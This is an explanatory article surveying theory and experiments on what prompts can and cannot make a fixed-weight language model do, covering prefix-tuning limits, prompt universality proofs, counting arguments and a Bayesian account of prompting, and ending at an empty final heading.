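# What prompting can and cannot change in language model behaviour without fine-tuning

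## What a prompt is and what it leaves fixed

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to get a response. Prompting is the easiest way to change how a model behaves, because it requires no training and anyone who can type can do it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, list two other ways: adjusting the numbers inside the model, and editing or re-ranking its output. Developers often try written instructions first when they want a model to be more accurate, less biased or better suited to a particular country.

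### From tokens to probabilities

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with only four possible continuations, the network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the longer sequence through the network again. This repeats until it draws a special end token.

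The draw also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Setting it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Changing it can therefore change the output even when the prompt and the model stay the same, so a careful experiment on prompts has to hold the temperature constant.

The scores come out of a long calculation with the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Prompting uses the weights as they stand. Write θ for the weights, P for the prompt, x for the question and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product, one factor per token:

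p_θ(y | P, x) = p_θ(y₁ | P, x) × p_θ(y₂ | P, x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | P, x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same product, for a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) whose weights stay fixed. Each factor is the probability of a token given the text before it. A new prompt changes that preceding text in every factor, which probability theory calls conditioning and some theorists interpret in Bayesian terms. For example, if the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" gets a high probability as the next token because the training text contained many questions followed by their answers. Once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" gets a high probability too. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

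Fixed weights do not in themselves make prompting weak. *Learning without training* (2025) gives a formula for a change of weights that would have the same effect as a prompt, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend it to the designs now in use. Inside the network, a matrix of weights W multiplies a vector z that represents the current token. With a prompt in front, the vector is a different one, z′. Now leave the prompt out and replace W by

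W + W(z′ − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

The altered matrix maps the old vector z to exactly Wz′, the result the prompt would have produced. A second small correction handles the part of the signal that bypasses the matrix. Goldwaser and colleagues computed such changes for two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion weights. One of their prompts asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The altered models produced nearly the same next-token scores without this prompt as the original models did with it.

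The change depends on z, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it for every token, and a model in ordinary use never makes this change. Apart from degenerate cases, every prompt corresponds to some change of weights, but the result doesn't guarantee that every weight change further training could make has a corresponding prompt.

### Kinds of prompt

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, usually written instructions. A soft prompt is a sequence of number vectors placed before the input. The network first turns every token into a vector, so an engineer can optimise the vectors directly. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) did this with T5, a family of Google models. The researchers froze the weights and adjusted only the added vectors, using the same kind of step-by-step error reduction that sets the weights in training.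 Once the models had billions of weights, the soft prompts matched the results of retraining the entire model, and they beat written prompts used with GPT-3 by a large margin.

The vectors in a soft prompt need not correspond to any words. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), which trained soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors, points out that they can occupy regions of the model's input space that natural language does not reach. The success of a soft prompt is therefore weak evidence about what a typed prompt can do. Soft prompting also requires labelled examples and access to the inside of the model, so it is closer to training than to writing.

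Hard prompts can have more than one author. Chatbot developers usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's messages and does not display. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, was 1,700 words long by Jurafsky and Martin's count and included rules on subjects as different as bullet points and nuclear weapons. In the product above, the system prompt and the user's message form one sequence to the right of the bar.

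Zero-shot prompting gives instructions without worked examples, and few-shot prompting includes a few in the prompt. The weights stay the same in both cases, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) stresses; the examples steer the model better but take up some of the limited input space.

### What training has already put in place

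Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and almost every model that the public uses has had a good deal of it. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, largely from the web. The resulting model is often useless as an assistant, because it can continue a request reasonably without doing what the user wanted. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two such failures of an early GPT model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

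Instruction tuning fixes most of this by training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. Next, in preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the one they prefer. A last stage rewards the model for correct answers in areas where a program can check them, such as mathematics.

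A plain-English request works on a chatbot because fine-tuning trained the model to respond to such requests. Experiments that use "prompting alone" on such a model therefore test both the prompt and the earlier fine-tuning. When an instruction fails, the cause may just as easily be a habit from fine-tuning as something the model didn't learn in pretraining.

### Three things a prompt can do

The simplest use of a prompt is to give the model information. Someone who wants a model to draft and sign an email gives it their name and job title, which the weights are unlikely to contain. Pasting in the minutes of a meeting for a summary is another example. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting terms and techniques, lists such additional information among the common components of a prompt.

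A prompt can also indicate which task or character the user wants. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Pretend you are a shepherd and write a limerick about llamas". A prompt can convey a task even without an instruction. After "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:", a model will supply the Spanish for "morning". The example indicates that the task is translation rather than teaching the model Spanish. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading here because the skill may already have been in the training data. Elicitation usually means bringing out knowledge or ability that the weights already hold. Consistent with this, Jurafsky and Martin cite a finding that worked examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, apparently because examples help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer.

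Then there is the instruction to write out intermediate steps before answering, text that now commonly goes by the name of thinking. In a school problem that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, Albert buys two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, and eats the lot. A model that works step by step writes that the large pizzas make 32 slices and the small ones 16, and only then adds them up to 48. Every line it writes joins the sequence, so the final number depends on the two partial sums as well as on the question. With t for the steps, and a sum over all the steps the model might write:

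p_θ(y | P, x) = Σₜ p_θ(t | P, x) × p_θ(y | P, x, t)

A prompt does not change the model's weights. It makes useful steps more probable and gives the model more rounds of calculation before it produces an answer.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, trace how step-by-step reasoning moved from prompts into weights. Researchers first elicited it with few-shot examples that included reasoning steps, then found that adding "let's think step by step" was enough. Developers later trained the behaviour into models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Current models reason this way by default, so a 2022 study that found a large gain from the phrase does not reliably show how much it helps today. The steps are also generated text like any other output, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* warns against treating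 them as a faithful account of the calculation inside the model.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

The claim that prompting cannot do something may mean that no suitable prompt exists, that one exists but nobody can feasibly find it, or that a known prompt works only in some cases. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

Non-existence is the strongest claim. Bhargava and colleagues make it precise with the notion of a reachable set: the outputs that at least one prompt, usually up to some maximum length, can make the model produce from a given starting text. If an output lies outside the set, every prompt of that length fails, including strings of gibberish that no person would think to try. Yu and colleagues prove limits of this kind for hard prompts. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*,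 locate another limit in the message itself, with the case of a patient who reports pain only as a whole number from 1 to 10 and so sends the same message for severities that call for different treatment. (A fuller description would shrink that particular error, so the example counts against the scale more than against language.)

Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be hard to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, far too many to try. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can bring a given model below a given error on a given set of questions is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and there probably isn't one. The theorem concerns the worst case. Prompt optimisers, programs that search for the prompt with the best score on sample tasks, often find good prompts, but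 a good prompt may exist even when they fail to find one.

The last meaning is the most common in practice and the easiest to overlook, because the prompt did work when somebody tried it. *TextReg* (2026) gives the example of counting objects. An instruction that describes a general counting procedure helps with any list, while one tied to a particular entity helps with far fewer, and a search that scores prompts on a small sample can end up choosing the narrow kind. Yu and colleagues derive how many sample questions would rule this out, a number that grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Their formula is very conservative. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes about 890,000 questions to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate on the sample is within ten percentage points of the true one. Hardly anyone tests on that scale, but the relationship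 is still a reason to distrust long prompts tuned on few examples.

A prompt can also become less effective when the model changes. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that a good prompt for GPT-4o may not be good for its successor, GPT-5, and that detailed structure can hinder the stronger model.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different meanings. Only a proof can establish that no prompt will produce a given behaviour, and it does so for the idealised model in its assumptions. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of wording. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) varied only the prompt and kept the model, input, sampling procedure and answer format fixed, though their results cover only three small models and the prompts they chose. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, measure how often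 a prompted model is right, but an average can hide which people the errors affect. Bias audits look for this by comparing how a model treats different social groups. Value surveys compare a model's answers with those of human respondents, so they measure professed opinions more than conduct. Commercial products show what happens at full scale with real users, but outsiders seldom know what else the company changed at the same time.

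## Proofs about which behaviours some prompt could produce

Since 2023, theorists have proved that a fixed transformer can compute anything a computer can if it receives the right prompt. They have also proved that some very simple tasks cannot be done with any prompt. These results are compatible mainly because they concern different transformers. In the broadest positive results, the theorist designs the network, whereas someone writing a prompt has to use the network that training produced.

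### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, construct a single transformer with finitely many weights and prove that for every computable function there is one prompt that makes the transformer compute that function on inputs of every length. A function is computable, as sorting a list and multiplying two numbers are, if some program with unlimited time and memory returns the right output for every input. Computer scientists call a system that can compute every computable function Turing-complete.

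The prompt in this construction is a program for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s, each with a head resting on one cell. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the cell under a head holds a particular digit. These operations are enough to imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A jump from instruction 2 to instruction 5 is written as a token for the test, three plus signs for the distance, and a closing mark, so a vocabulary of 23 tokens can express jumps of any distance. Qiu and colleagues give a program of fewer than 40 instructions that checks whether a string of brackets is properly matched.

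The weights act as an interpreter for this language. The transformer has no tapes, so it writes out each step of the program as thinking and reconstructs the state of the machine from that record. For example, it works out a head's current position from the number of left and right moves so far. Once the program halts, the transformer writes the result after a special marker. A calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t tokens of thinking.

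The result depends on the transformer thinking before it answers. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a transformer which answers immediately cannot tell, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is odd. The thinking also makes the result non-trivial, because a finite network cannot have memorised infinitely many computable functions, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs.

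The proof uses an idealised network with exact arithmetic and attention heads that put all their weight on the highest-scoring position, whereas real heads spread it over many. More importantly, Qiu and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand so that it would execute their language. The theorem shows that fixed weights don't prevent generality if they are suitably chosen, but it doesn't show whether pretraining on web text produces anything similar.

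### A prompt as a table of examples

Other positive theorems concern approximating functions of continuous quantities to within any chosen margin of error. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove such a result for soft prompts in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. They first round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. With one input number and one output number, each rounded to ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ of them. They then assign a soft prompt to each function and construct a transformer that contains all the functions, so the prompt does little more than select which one the transformer computes. A finer grid reduces the error but enormously increases the number of functions.

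Later proofs work with simpler transformers. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a result in which one attention head suffices and the number of layers grows in proportion to sequence length.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a network with one attention layer and weights that are drawn at random, not designed or trained. They prove that for almost every such draw, the network can approximate any Hölder function on a bounded, smooth region when given a suitable soft prompt. A Hölder function has no sudden jumps, because the difference between its values at any two points x and x′ is at most L‖x − x′‖^α, for some constant L and an exponent α between 0 and 1.

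The proof relies on a resemblance between attention and kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s. Given example inputs x₁, … xₙ with known outputs y₁, … yₙ, kernel regression estimates the output at a new point x as a weighted average in which nearby examples count for more:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose it was 10 degrees at one o'clock and 20 degrees at two. With a bandwidth of half an hour, the estimate for a quarter past one is about 12.7 degrees.

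Attention also computes a weighted average, and its weights are also exponentials, in this case of scores that the network calculates for each pair of positions. Hsu and Lai therefore look for one prompt vector per example whose score matches the exponent in wᵢ. Multiplied out, the exponent is

−‖x‖²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

The first term is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The rest is x times a fixed vector, plus a fixed number, which is exactly the form of an attention score. Finding each prompt vector then means solving a few linear equations, with one more to make the vector contribute the output yᵢ. With random weights, these equations are almost always solvable. The new point also attends to itself, which has no counterpart in kernel regression. Hsu and Lai make this share of the attention negligible by raising the scores of all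 the prompt vectors.

Guaranteeing a small error requires a long prompt. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks like n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and d the number of dimensions of the region. For α = 1, halving the bound takes about three times as many vectors in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten dimensions.

The prompt's vectors encode a table of examples, which contains all the information about the target function. The network only averages these examples. Like other results about soft prompts, this is weak evidence about what a typed prompt can do.

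### What a prefix does to one attention layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) calculate what a prefix can change in an arbitrary trained network. They study prefix-tuning, which places optimised vectors before the content at every layer. Every hard or soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix of this kind, so any limit on what these prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

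In an attention layer, position i gives position j of the content a weight A_ij, which depends on the scores s_ij:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σᵣ exp(s_ir)

Now put one prefix vector in front, with score s_i0. In the first layer the content vectors are the same as before, so the numerator does not change. The denominator gains a term:

A′_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + Σᵣ exp(s_ir)) = A_ij (1 − A′_i0)

Here A′_i0 is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Every content weight shrinks by the same factor, so no prefix can change the ratio between two content weights. For example, if two content tokens had weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the prefix receives 0.6 of the attention, their new weights are 0.30 and 0.10, which is still a ratio of three to one.

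The layer's output at position i is an average of value vectors, one per position, using these weights. Write tᵢ for the output without the prefix and b for the prefix's own value vector. Then

t′ᵢ = A′_i0 b + (1 − A′_i0) tᵢ

The prefix moves the output towards the vector b, and the content affects only how far it moves. A longer prefix supplies several such vectors to mix. Fine-tuning is less restricted because it can directly change the attention scores between content tokens.

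Petrov and colleagues illustrated the difference with a one-layer transformer trained to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85 per cent accuracy, while training a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0 per cent. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not alter that order. When they trained a model on four tasks, including sorting in both directions, without indicating which one was wanted, a prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

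In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix made the model combine tasks, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93 per cent accuracy. On a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, a prefix reached only 1 per cent. Petrov and colleagues also used a four-layer model to compare a prefix with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small, compactly described change to the weights. Both had the same number of adjustable values, but LoRA reached 92 per cent on the counting task and the prefix 0, so a shortage of adjustable values does not seem to explain the prefix's failure.

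The theoretical conclusion is weaker for models with more than one layer, however. The second layer receives vectors that already contain a share of b, so its score for a pair of positions i and j includes a new part that depends on j. This part can raise one content token's score relative to another's. Raising the second token's score by about 2.2 relative to the first turns a ratio of three to one into one to three. A prefix can thus change the attention pattern from the second layer on. In a simplified two-layer case, Petrov and colleagues show that fine-tuning still has more freedom, because it can add a part that depends on i and j jointly. Real models have dozens of layers with further non-linear steps between them, and the derivation gives no limit for the whole stack.

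In October 2023, Petrov and colleagues' abstract called soft prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In April 2024, they changed this to "potentially less expressive" and replaced "cannot learn novel tasks" with "may not be able to". The revised introduction still calls fine-tuning strictly more powerful, but the proof supports only the more cautious wording.

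The derivation also does not fully cover two common ways of prompting. It may not apply when an instruction comes after the text it refers to, because the instruction's internal vectors then depend on that text. It also treats the content as fixed, whereas a model prompted to think adds new content, and Qiu and colleagues' transformer gets its power from that added content.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

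Some tasks are provably impossible to get a one-layer transformer to do by prompting. Wang and colleagues construct datasets of as few as two examples that a given one-layer transformer cannot reproduce with a soft prompt of any length.

The formula for t′ᵢ shows why. If two inputs differ at the start but end in the same token, the prompt's value vectors have the same average, b, at that last token, because the prompt and the last token are the same for both inputs. The prompt can therefore only move each output at that token in a straight line towards b. If the first output has to move due east at ground level and the second due north at a height of one metre, b would have to be at both heights, which is impossible. A longer prompt can change where b is, but both outputs would still move towards the same point.

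The part of the layer that follows attention might map many different vectors to the correct output, so the theorem has to assume a limit on how many. Under that assumption, no prompt can produce the correct output, so a better search for prompts would not help.

Wang and colleagues also compare how many adjustable values a soft prompt and LoRA need to memorise n examples in a single layer. For a soft prompt, the number must grow at least in proportion to n, while for LoRA proportional growth is enough. For deeper networks, they give conditions under which prompting can at best reproduce functions that never give two inputs the same output. Taken literally, that would rule out labelling two different film reviews "positive". Chatbots do this easily from a written prompt, so either they do not meet the conditions or the theorem rules out only exactly equal output vectors, which two reviews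 do not need in order to share a label.

Meyer and colleagues (2025) prove that the amount of information a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. For hard prompts, a linear bound follows from the size of the vocabulary. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is about 131,000, so a prompt of n tokens carries at most 17n bits.

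### Counting prompts and answers

A counting argument proves that short written prompts cannot produce every longer answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ answers of twenty tokens. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, each prompt leads to one answer to a given question, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 10⁵⁰ of the possible answers, whatever the model's weights. If the model samples randomly instead, at most 100 answers per prompt can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. Ten-token prompts can therefore make at most 10⁵² answers that likely, which is one in 10⁴⁸ of the possible answers.

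This limit is less restrictive in practice, because nearly all of those 10¹⁰⁰ answers are gibberish. If a sensible text had 100 plausible continuations at every token, there would be 10⁴⁰ sensible twenty-token answers, far fewer than there are ten-token prompts. Counting alone therefore doesn't rule out that every sensible answer has a prompt that produces it.

The counting argument gives a stronger limit when one prompt must fix the answers to many questions. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the answers follow no pattern, a prompt that fixes all of them needs at least 61 tokens in the worst case, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of questions. But a rule such as "answer yes if the number is even" covers any number of questions in a few words, provided the model can already apply it. Counting arguments therefore limit how many arbitrary facts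 a prompt can supply much more than they limit which rule it can choose.

The counting limit does not apply to soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens of Meta's LLaMA-7B as a one-token prompt and obtained 24,426 different completions. They then found 46,812 different ten-token sequences by varying a single soft vector, and had not exhausted the possibilities.

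### What length does to a written prompt

Yu and colleagues prove the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier by translating logic puzzles called 3-SAT into prompting problems. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. For every puzzle, they construct a transformer and a task such that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast general way to test whether a suitable prompt exists would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. The prompting problem remains NP-complete even when the task has only one question and one required answer. But transformers that encode logic puzzles are unusual, so the problem may be much easier for ordinary tasks.

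Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt has little effect on the average error per token when the answer is much longer than the prompt. With fixed weights, attention scores are bounded, so a few prompt tokens receive an ever smaller share of attention as the answer grows. A model that does badly on a long answer without a prompt will therefore do almost as badly with a short prompt.

An average per token can hide a large change in behaviour, though. Suppose an instruction to reply in French raises the probability of a French first word from 0.001 to 0.9, and that the model would continue in French after that word anyway. The logarithmic error falls by 6.8 in total, which is less than 0.01 per token over an answer of 1,000 tokens, so the theorem's measure barely changes even though the whole answer is now in French. The theorem is therefore more relevant to long proofs, where each step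 is a new chance to go wrong, than to style or language, which the opening words can determine.

At the other extreme, if the prompt is long enough, a fixed transformer gives almost the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. If N such questions have N different correct answers, the average error is at least about ln N, which is the error from giving each answer an equal chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that lengthening a prompt does not bring the steady gains that more weights and training data bring. Prompts whose length is proportional to the length of the answer can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only some transformers and tasks.

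Together, the two effects give a stronger theorem. For some sets of questions, no transformer of the kind Yu and colleagues study can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of polynomial length, meaning a length no greater than a fixed multiple of some fixed power of the answer's length. If answers can be arbitrarily long, prompts must grow with them, and the longer the prompt, the less the network can distinguish two different questions. If answers have a maximum length, Yu and colleagues show that one can design a transformer for a given set of questions so that prompts can produce every possible set of answers.

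All these results on length are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens beyond some length that depends on the network. They do not give that length for any commercial model. The 1,700-word system prompt described earlier is far longer than most questions that follow it, yet the model still responds to the question.

Yu and colleagues ran a small test on 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They compared a generic instruction with short hints, each about a tenth as long as the answer it came from. The numbers are problems solved at the first attempt:

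| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| "Please provide a strict proof step by step" | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for the problem at hand | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The generic instruction changed nothing, as the theorem on short prompts would suggest, but models that already work step by step would give the same result. The gains from hints are large, but Yu and colleagues condensed the hints from the correct answers, so the third row mostly measures how much it helps to be told how to solve the problem. In the last row, the models sometimes applied a hint meant for another problem, such as using a template for counting arrangements on a question about logarithms. But every model still did much better with all 90 hints than with none, so a prompt of that size was far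 from obscuring the question.

The guarantee behind the earlier figure of 890,000 sample questions holds for every transformer. Yu and colleagues also construct a transformer for which too small a sample is badly misleading. With 100 sample questions, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a prompt of 44 tokens, there are enough possible prompts to match each possible sample with its own. Given a prompt, the transformer answers the questions in the matching sample correctly and all others incorrectly. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, some prompt is perfect on the sample but fails on at least 95 per cent of questions overall. No sensible model works like this, but because of such cases, a guarantee for all models requires a sample that grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

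### Some transformer or this transformer

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the order of "some" and "every" is clear. Qiu and colleagues prove a statement of this form:

There is a transformer such that, for every computable function, there is a prompt that makes the transformer compute it.

Somebody with a chatbot needs a different one:

For this trained transformer, and for the behaviour I want, there is a prompt that produces it.

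The second statement does not follow from the first, just as one library owning every novel by Balzac does not mean that the local branch does. The first statement also does not hold for every transformer. Petrov and colleagues point out that a layer whose weights are all zero destroys the information passing through it, and no prefix can restore that information. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer, but the example refutes the general claim.

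The order of the quantifiers is only part of the explanation. Hsu and Lai prove their result for almost every random network, but this does not contradict the limits on a single attention layer, because their content is just one token, the point at which the network should evaluate the function. With one content token, there are no ratios between content weights to preserve, and no two inputs can share a last token and differ before it. The obstacles found by Petrov and by Wang and their colleagues therefore do not arise.

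Qiu and colleagues' result and the strongest theorem of Yu and colleagues both allow any choice of weights, so a different assumption separates them. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the special construction of the Turing-complete transformer. An especially important part of that construction seems to be its attention, which can put all its weight on a single token however long the sequence becomes, so the program in the prompt keeps its influence. In the networks that Yu and colleagues analyse, attention spreads out, and each token's share shrinks as the sequence grows. Qiu and colleagues also allow unlimited reasoning steps before the answer, while Yu and colleagues score the answer directly.

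Trained language models lie somewhere between the hand-built interpreter and the random layer, and none of these theorems determines where. That depends on what training put into the weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses what a model learned in training to derive limits of a different kind.

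## Prompting as conditioning on what training covered

Genewein and colleagues derive limits on prompting from the aim of pretraining, which is to predict the next token with minimal error. A network that fully achieves this aim predicts like an ideal statistician who knows every task in the training data and how common each one was, but must infer the current task from the text so far. A prompt supplies evidence about that task. For tasks as simple as predicting coin flips, one can calculate exactly how much the best prompt achieves.

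### Tasks and their weights

A task in this theory is any source of sequences with its own probabilities, such as a coin with a particular bias or a genre of writing. Write πᵢ for the share of training sequences that came from task i, and pᵢ for the probabilities under that task. Given the text so far, s, the predictor with the smallest average error is a weighted average over the tasks:

p(next | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) × pᵢ(next | s), where wᵢ(s) = πᵢ pᵢ(s) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(s)

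A task gets a large weight if it was common in training and the text so far is probable under it. A task's share of the training data is its prior, and its updated weight is its posterior. A prompt changes the weights but not the predictions under each task. A task that never occurred in training has a prior of zero, so its weight stays at zero whatever the prompt.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the training sequences came from a fair coin and 1 per cent from a coin that always lands tails. Seven tails in a row have a probability of 1/128 with the fair coin and 1 with the other. Multiplying these by each coin's share of the training sequences gives 0.0077 and 0.01, so after a prompt of seven tails, the probability that the sequence came from the always-tails coin is 56 per cent. Most prompts reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the task, but Genewein and colleagues use a similar case to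 show that an unusual prompt can increase it.

In their main experiments, training covers coins of every bias from 0 to 1, all equally common. The sum becomes an integral, and after h heads in n flips the ideal predictor gives another head the probability

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after one head.

### When an optimal prompt exists

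Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if the prompted predictor does about as well on the target as a predictor designed for that target alone. They show that such a prompt always exists for an ideal predictor if the target is a single task that training covered. A long enough sequence of the right kind brings that task's weight close to 1, so the other tasks hardly affect the predictions.

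An optimal prompt may not exist if the target is a mixture of tasks. Matching a mixture requires the predictor to keep weight on several tasks, but long prompts tend to concentrate it on one. If the predictor was trained on coins of every bias, for example, its weights form a single hump both before and after a prompt of any length, so no prompt can split them into two separate peaks.

The other negative case is a substantially new task, which requires behaviour unlike that of any task in training. A coin whose exact bias never came up in the training sample is not new in this sense, because training covered the whole range of biases.

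The limit on mixtures has exceptions. A predictor trained on only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, still gives them equal weight after a prompt with as many heads as tails. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that treats the prompt as a program for computing the desired mixture, much like the interpreter that Qiu and colleagues built. Even Solomonoff's universal predictor, a theoretical mixture of all computable sources, has prompts that bring it close to any computable target. The known prompts can be extremely long, and whether short ones would work is an open problem.

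### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias. They used a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. They then used sequences of 50 flips to adapt the networks to a new target, either by adding a prefix or by changing the weights, and tested them on sequences of up to 200 flips.

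When the target was a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, soft prompts of six vectors reached the optimum in both networks. Most forms of weight tuning also did very well. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 hard prompts of six tokens, and none reached the optimum.

Laplace's rule shows why. After a prompt of one head and five tails, it gives the next head a probability of 2/8, or 0.25. If the next three flips are heads, this rises to 5/11, or 0.45, when it should stay at 0.2. Six flips are too little evidence to establish the coin's bias. With 200 heads and 800 tails in the prompt, the ideal predictor would give 0.201, and three more heads would raise it only to 0.203. However, the trained networks might not predict well from a prompt ten times as long as their training sequences. Training covered the task and a good hard prompt exists in theory, but it would have to be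 longer than six flips.

A soft vector has 128 adjustable numbers, so it can carry more information than a single flip. Genewein and colleagues also tried prefixes with only two adjustable numbers per position, and these did not reach the optimum either.

The other target was an equal mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and the other with 0.8. Each sequence came from one of the coins, with no indication of which. After one head, the ideal predictor gives the 0.8 coin a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.2, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After five heads, the weights are proportional to 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, about 1,000 to 1, and the probability is just under 0.8. It never goes above 0.8, because neither coin lands heads more often than that.

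A predictor that follows Laplace's rule has no such ceiling. The table shows its probability of another head with no prompt and with each of two prompts. Both prompts contain equal numbers of heads and tails, because any other prompt would favour one of two equally likely coins.

| Flips so far | Ideal for the mixture | No prompt | Prompt: one head, one tail | Prompt: three heads, three tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
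| One head | 0.68 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Five heads | 0.80 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Twenty heads | 0.80 | 21/22 = 0.95 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Without a prompt, the predictor's estimate is almost right after one head but too high later. A balanced prompt makes the estimate rise more slowly, so it is more accurate after twenty heads but less accurate after one. An ideal predictor would identify the coin quickly, and its estimate would then level off. Adding flips at the start cannot produce that pattern.

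As expected, no prefix of any kind brought the trained networks to the optimum on the mixture. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors made little difference. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer, and the results held beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. Weight tuning can change how the network updates its predictions after each flip. However, the tuned network is no longer suited to the original range of coins, though a saved copy of the old weights still would be.

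### Why the best prompt can look wrong

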